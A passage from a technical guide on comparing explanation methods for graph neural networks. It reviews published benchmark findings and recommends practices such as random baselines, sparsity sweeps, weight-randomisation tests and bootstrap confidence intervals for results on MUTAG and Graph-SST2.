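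The GIN was harder than the GCN for GNNExplainer on some tasks and easier on others. On positive Grid-House graphs, GNNExplainer scored 0.78 with the GIN and 0.54 with the GCN. On Grid, where the network only has to detect a grid, it scored 0.33 with the GIN and 0.74 with the GCN. When the task was to label nodes, the GIN was the easiest design to explain, as measured by fidelity, and the hardest was ChebNet, which collects information from more distant nodes in every layer.

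The best explainer also changed with the task. SubgraphX did best on average across designs for graph classification, while GNNExplainer did best for node classification. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' advice to use GNNExplainer as a baseline only for node classification.

### One network, different classes

The ranking can also change between classes for the same network. The next table shows AUROC for the GCN. In Stars, the class depends on the number of star-shaped patterns. In House-Color, every node has a colour, and the class depends on whether one house is entirely blue or entirely green. A dash means that Longa and colleagues discarded the masks because their scores were nearly uniform.

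| Dataset and class | Node saliency | Edge saliency | Grad-CAM | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Grid-House, one pattern | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Grid-House, both patterns | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Stars, one | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Stars, two | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Stars, three or four | – | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| House-Color, blue | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
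| House-Color, green | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Edge saliency beats GNNExplainer in seven of the eight rows and needs far less computation. Node saliency is erratic, scoring 0.91 on one class of Grid-House and 0.14 on the other.

All four methods score below 0.5 for blue houses, and node saliency scores 0.00, meaning it ranked every node of the blue house below every node outside it. Longa and colleagues attribute such differences to "laziness". The network may detect only green houses and predict "blue" by default, in which case an explainer that ignores the blue house may be right.

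A perfect explanation can score poorly on fidelity. Longa and colleagues gave the Stars networks graphs made only of one, two, three or four separate stars, which are the exact ground truth. Every network predicted "three or four" each time, so the correct explanation of a one-star graph fails the sufficiency test. These networks use a sum readout, which they need for counting, and removing most of a graph changes the sum. A GIN with a sum readout could have the same problem on molecules.

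These results may not carry over to MUTAG or Graph-SST2. House-Color is the only one of the four datasets with informative node features, and the only one where the best single explainer scored nodes. Graph-SST2 has 768 features per word, so edge saliency may lose its advantage there. Longa and colleagues also explained predictions on training graphs. This matters little for their results because their training and test accuracies were similar, but it could matter on MUTAG because a network could memorise much of the dataset.

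### Simple baselines and random edges

He, Mishne and colleagues report that *GraphFramEx*, by Amara and colleagues, also found saliency to be a consistently strong baseline, often better than more sophisticated methods.

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, reached a less favourable conclusion after testing explainers on nine real datasets covering node classification, link prediction and graph classification. To measure faithfulness, they made slightly altered copies of an input, applied the same explanation mask to each, and averaged the difference between the network's outputs with and without the mask. Randomly chosen edges did as well as the explainers, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods did poorly on faithfulness and on stability, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

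The stability result is limited evidence against saliency, because an accurate gradient has to change when a small change to the input greatly alters how the network responds. The paper proves that the change in a gradient explanation is bounded by a quantity that grows with the network's weights. The faithfulness result is more worrying, but an explainer may fail to beat random edges because the test can't distinguish good masks from bad ones, as happened with retraining on MUTAG.

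Nerini and colleagues generated about two million explanations with eight explainers on ten tasks. Repeated runs on the same input and network generally gave similar results, which the study calls stability. But several widely used methods did poorly on "pertinence", a comparison with random rankings. No explainer was best on every measure.

Pertinence is the fraction of steps at which removing edges one by one in the explainer's order leaves a lower output than removing them in a random order, averaged over many random orders. Suppose the probability falls to 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40 with the explainer's order and to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 with a random one. The explainer's order gives a lower probability at two of the three steps, so its pertinence is 0.67 for this random order. Ties count against the explainer, so even a random ranking can average less than 0.5 if many removals leave the output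 unchanged.

### A new seed for the network or for the explainer

GNNExplainer's feature scores can change greatly when nothing about the task does. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, trained GCNs, GATs and GINs to separate two kinds of random graph. Erdős–Rényi graphs place links at random, while Barabási–Albert graphs grow by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. Each node had four features: its degree, clustering coefficient, neighbours' average degree and core number. (The core number is the largest $k$ for which the node survives when one repeatedly deletes all nodes with fewer than $k$ links.)

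Every GNN was 100% accurate, but the feature scores varied with the design, the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed. The only consistent result was the clustering coefficient's low score. In a harder task, with randomised versions of four real networks, the scores varied even more.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov find the variation between seeds the most alarming, and conclude that GNNExplainer's feature scores can't support general claims about how GNNs classify graphs. However, they also retrained the classifier when they changed the seed. As they acknowledge, the network may have learned to use different features, or GNNExplainer may have reached a different optimum. In the first case, the changed scores would be correct.

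They also criticize GNNExplainer for often not ranking degree first, although the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions. This argument is weaker, because a network could classify the graphs perfectly from core numbers, and an explainer would then be right to rank that feature first. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node brings three links, nearly every node has a core number of 3, while in an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same size and density, most nodes have a core number of 4.

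Kosan and colleagues ran GNNExplainer three times on fixed networks, and the runs shared about seven of ten edges on MUTAG. This is better evidence that GNNExplainer itself varies.

### Name the data and test the classifier

A comparison on MUTAG and Graph-SST2 should first state the number of graphs in each dataset. This helps readers tell whether the molecules came from MUTAG or Mutagenicity, as does the average molecule size, which is 18 atoms in MUTAG and 30 in Mutagenicity. For Graph-SST2, reporting the average length of the explained sentences also helps, because an average near 10 words instead of about 18 suggests that the graphs came from the training set.

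The classifier needs to be clearly better than chance on graphs it hasn't seen. Longa and colleagues dropped every network with less than 95% training accuracy, which excluded the GAT from three of their four graph tasks. Training accuracy is a poor check on MUTAG because a network can memorise 170 molecules. A single test split isn't much better. If a network classifies 17 of 19 test molecules correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 69% to 97%, and the lower end is close to the 66% it would get by always answering "mutagenic".

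Ten-fold cross-validation solves most of this problem. Each molecule gets its explanation from a network that didn't train on it, and the same accuracy over all 188 molecules has an interval of about 84% to 93%. If a classifier has collapsed, both fidelities are zero for every method, including random scores. If it is weak but hasn't collapsed, all the explainers may have an AUROC near 0.5 against the chemical ground truth.

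A trial run on data with known explanations can catch programming mistakes early. ShapeGGen, a generator in the GraphXAI library from Agarwal and colleagues, produces graphs with ground-truth explanations. If one method scores well below 0.5 on these graphs while the others do well, its code may have a reversed sign or the wrong class index.

### Fix the class and score the same elements

All three methods should explain the same class. The simplest choice is to use only correctly classified graphs and explain the predicted class. When the model outputs two logits, saliency and Grad-CAM should use the difference between them, because GNNExplainer's loss depends on that difference. If one method explains the true class and another the predicted class, the mismatch will affect their scores only on misclassified graphs, so comparing those graphs with the rest can reveal the mistake.

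Results for the two classes belong in separate columns because an average can hide a default class. A default class tends to produce low scores for every method on one class, as with the blue houses. If only one method scores low, the fault is more likely to be in that method or its code.

The methods should also score the same elements. Nodes are the better choice for Graph-SST2, using gradient times input for saliency and a node mask for GNNExplainer. On MUTAG, a separate comparison of bonds can include edge saliency and GNNExplainer's edge mask, but should leave out Grad-CAM because it doesn't score bonds directly.

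If some conversion is unavoidable, two random baselines are worth running. One assigns random scores to the nodes, and the other assigns them to the edges and converts them the same way as the explainer's scores. Any consistent difference in fidelity between the two comes from the conversion.

### Vary the sparsity and report both fidelities

A single sparsity level can favour one method. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in an experimental survey of explainers, add that its effect varies between graphs. Removing half of a node's neighbourhood may overturn a prediction if the neighbourhood is small but leave it unchanged if the neighbourhood is large. They were writing about node classification, but the same should hold for short and long sentences in Graph-SST2.

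Five sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.9 are enough to show whether the ranking is stable. For a MUTAG molecule with 18 atoms, the explanation keeps nine atoms at 0.5 and about two at 0.9. The three atoms of a nitro group fit at 0.8, where the explanation keeps about four atoms, but not at 0.9. If two methods' curves cross, each method is better over only part of the range.

Nerini and colleagues avoid choosing a level by removing edges in the explainer's order and counting how many removals it takes to change the predicted class. A lower count is better, and they stop at 100. This works well when the evidence is concentrated in a few edges. But if "mutagenic" is the network's default class, the prediction may never change, and every method then gets the same maximum count.

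The results should include both Fidelity+ and Fidelity-. GNNExplainer would look useful on Graph-SST2 if only Fidelity- were reported, but its Fidelity+ was almost the same as that of random scores. The random baseline should average at least 20 selections per graph, so that it doesn't depend on one lucky selection. The removal method must also stay the same, since changing it can change the ranking of the explainers.

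### Repeat GNNExplainer and tune it

Measuring GNNExplainer's own variation requires saving the trained network and changing only the explainer's seed. Five networks with five explainer seeds each give 25 sets of scores. If the five runs on one network differ as much as runs on different networks, most of the variation comes from the explainer's search. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov could not separate this variation from the variation caused by retraining the network.

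Saliency and Grad-CAM should each give the same scores on every run, apart from rounding. If they don't, the network is probably still in training mode with dropout switched on.

Stability scores need a random baseline too. Nerini and colleagues scale each edge mask to length 1 and define stability as 1 minus half the distance between two masks. Two unrelated masks with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would get about 0.65, and a mask that gives every edge the same score would get a perfect 1, so high stability is no evidence that a mask is correct.

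Averaging the masks from several seeds gives steadier scores but changes the method. If the search keeps one of two interchangeable nitro groups at random, the averaged mask gives both groups about half the full score. The averaged mask may be a better explanation, but averaging should be reported as a separate method with its own running time.

GNNExplainer also needs tuning, mainly of its learning rate, number of steps and penalty weights. If the loss is still falling at the last step and most mask weights are between 0.27 and 0.73, the search was usually too short. The entropy weight needs particular care on sentence graphs, where PyTorch Geometric's default can raise the scores of many irrelevant edges. The other methods should be tuned as carefully, including the choice of layer for Grad-CAM and the rule that reduces a gradient to one score.

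Tuning should use graphs excluded from the final scores, such as the 872 validation sentences of Graph-SST2 or part of each training fold of MUTAG. If Fidelity+ has a standard deviation of 0.3 between molecules, its average over 19 molecules has a standard error of 0.07. If someone tries twelve equally good settings on those molecules and the errors are independent, the best will look about 0.11 better than average by chance. In practice, the effect is smaller because all the settings are scored on the same molecules, which makes their errors correlated. A gain that disappears on new molecules is a sign that the settings were tuned on the molecules used for scoring.

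Running time may limit how much of this is practical. GNNExplainer took about 16 seconds per BBBP molecule in the SubgraphX paper. At that speed, one run would take 50 minutes on MUTAG's 188 molecules and eight hours on Graph-SST2's 1,821 test sentences. All 25 runs on the sentences would take more than eight days, but using the same random sample of 300 sentences for every method would cut that to about 33 hours. Saliency and Grad-CAM are unlikely to be the bottleneck. Hardware and settings make a large difference, so timing ten graphs first is sensible.

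### Randomise the network's weights

An explanation of a trained network should change when random numbers replace the network's weights. If it doesn't, the scores probably reflect the input graph more than what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues developed this test for image classifiers in 2018. According to a summary of the results by He, Mishne and colleagues, some methods behaved much like edge detectors, which trace outlines in a picture, so their maps could look convincing without explaining the prediction.

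For a GNN, the test works as follows:

1. Score the nodes of each graph with the trained network.
2. Replace the classifier's weights with random values and score the same class again.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.
4. Randomise the last message-passing layer as well, then the one before it, and repeat the comparison each time until no trained weights remain.

The correlation should fall towards zero. Some harmless correlation may remain because even an untrained GIN sums messages, which tends to give well-connected atoms larger vectors. Comparing the scores with a ranking of atoms by number of bonds shows how much of the correlation this explains.

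For GNNExplainer, the baseline is the correlation between repeated runs on the trained network, which can be well below 1. If two such runs correlate at only 0.4, a correlation of 0.35 after randomisation means that the trained weights had little influence on the ranking. Without the repeated runs, 0.35 would look like a large drop from 1.

Unsigned saliency can fail this test. In the three-node example, reversing the signs of the two classifier weights reverses the prediction but leaves every gradient norm unchanged. Random scores pass the test, so it can rule out a method but can't replace the fidelity scores.

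### Put an interval on each difference

The most useful number for comparing two methods is the average difference between their scores on the same graphs. Pairing the scores removes variation that affects both methods, such as some molecules being easier to explain than others. A bootstrap gives an interval by repeatedly drawing graphs at random, with replacement, and recomputing the average:

```python
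import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
diff = fid_gradcam - fid_gnnexplainer    # one value per graph
draws = rng.integers(0, len(diff), size=(10000, len(diff)))
low, high = np.percentile(diff[draws].mean(axis=1), [2.5, 97.5])
```

For GNNExplainer, each graph's score should first be averaged over the explainer seeds. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% intervals are roughly:

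| Graphs | Interval around the average difference |
|---|---|
| 19 MUTAG test molecules | ±0.14 |
| All 188 MUTAG molecules | ±0.04 |
| 300 Graph-SST2 sentences | ±0.03 |
| All 1,821 Graph-SST2 test sentences | ±0.01 |

In the benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, Grad-CAM scored 0.146 higher than GNNExplainer in Fidelity+ on Graph-SST2. A difference of that size would be clear on 300 sentences but barely detectable on one MUTAG test split. Without a confidence interval, readers could mistake a ranking that depends on how the molecules were split for a stable one.

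The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the choice of graphs and treats the network as fixed, so a narrow interval on Graph-SST2 can still reflect a peculiarity of one trained GCN. Reporting the average difference separately for each of the five networks shows whether the result holds across them. If Grad-CAM leads on three networks and GNNExplainer on two, the comparison hasn't established which is better for that architecture, even if it used many sentences.
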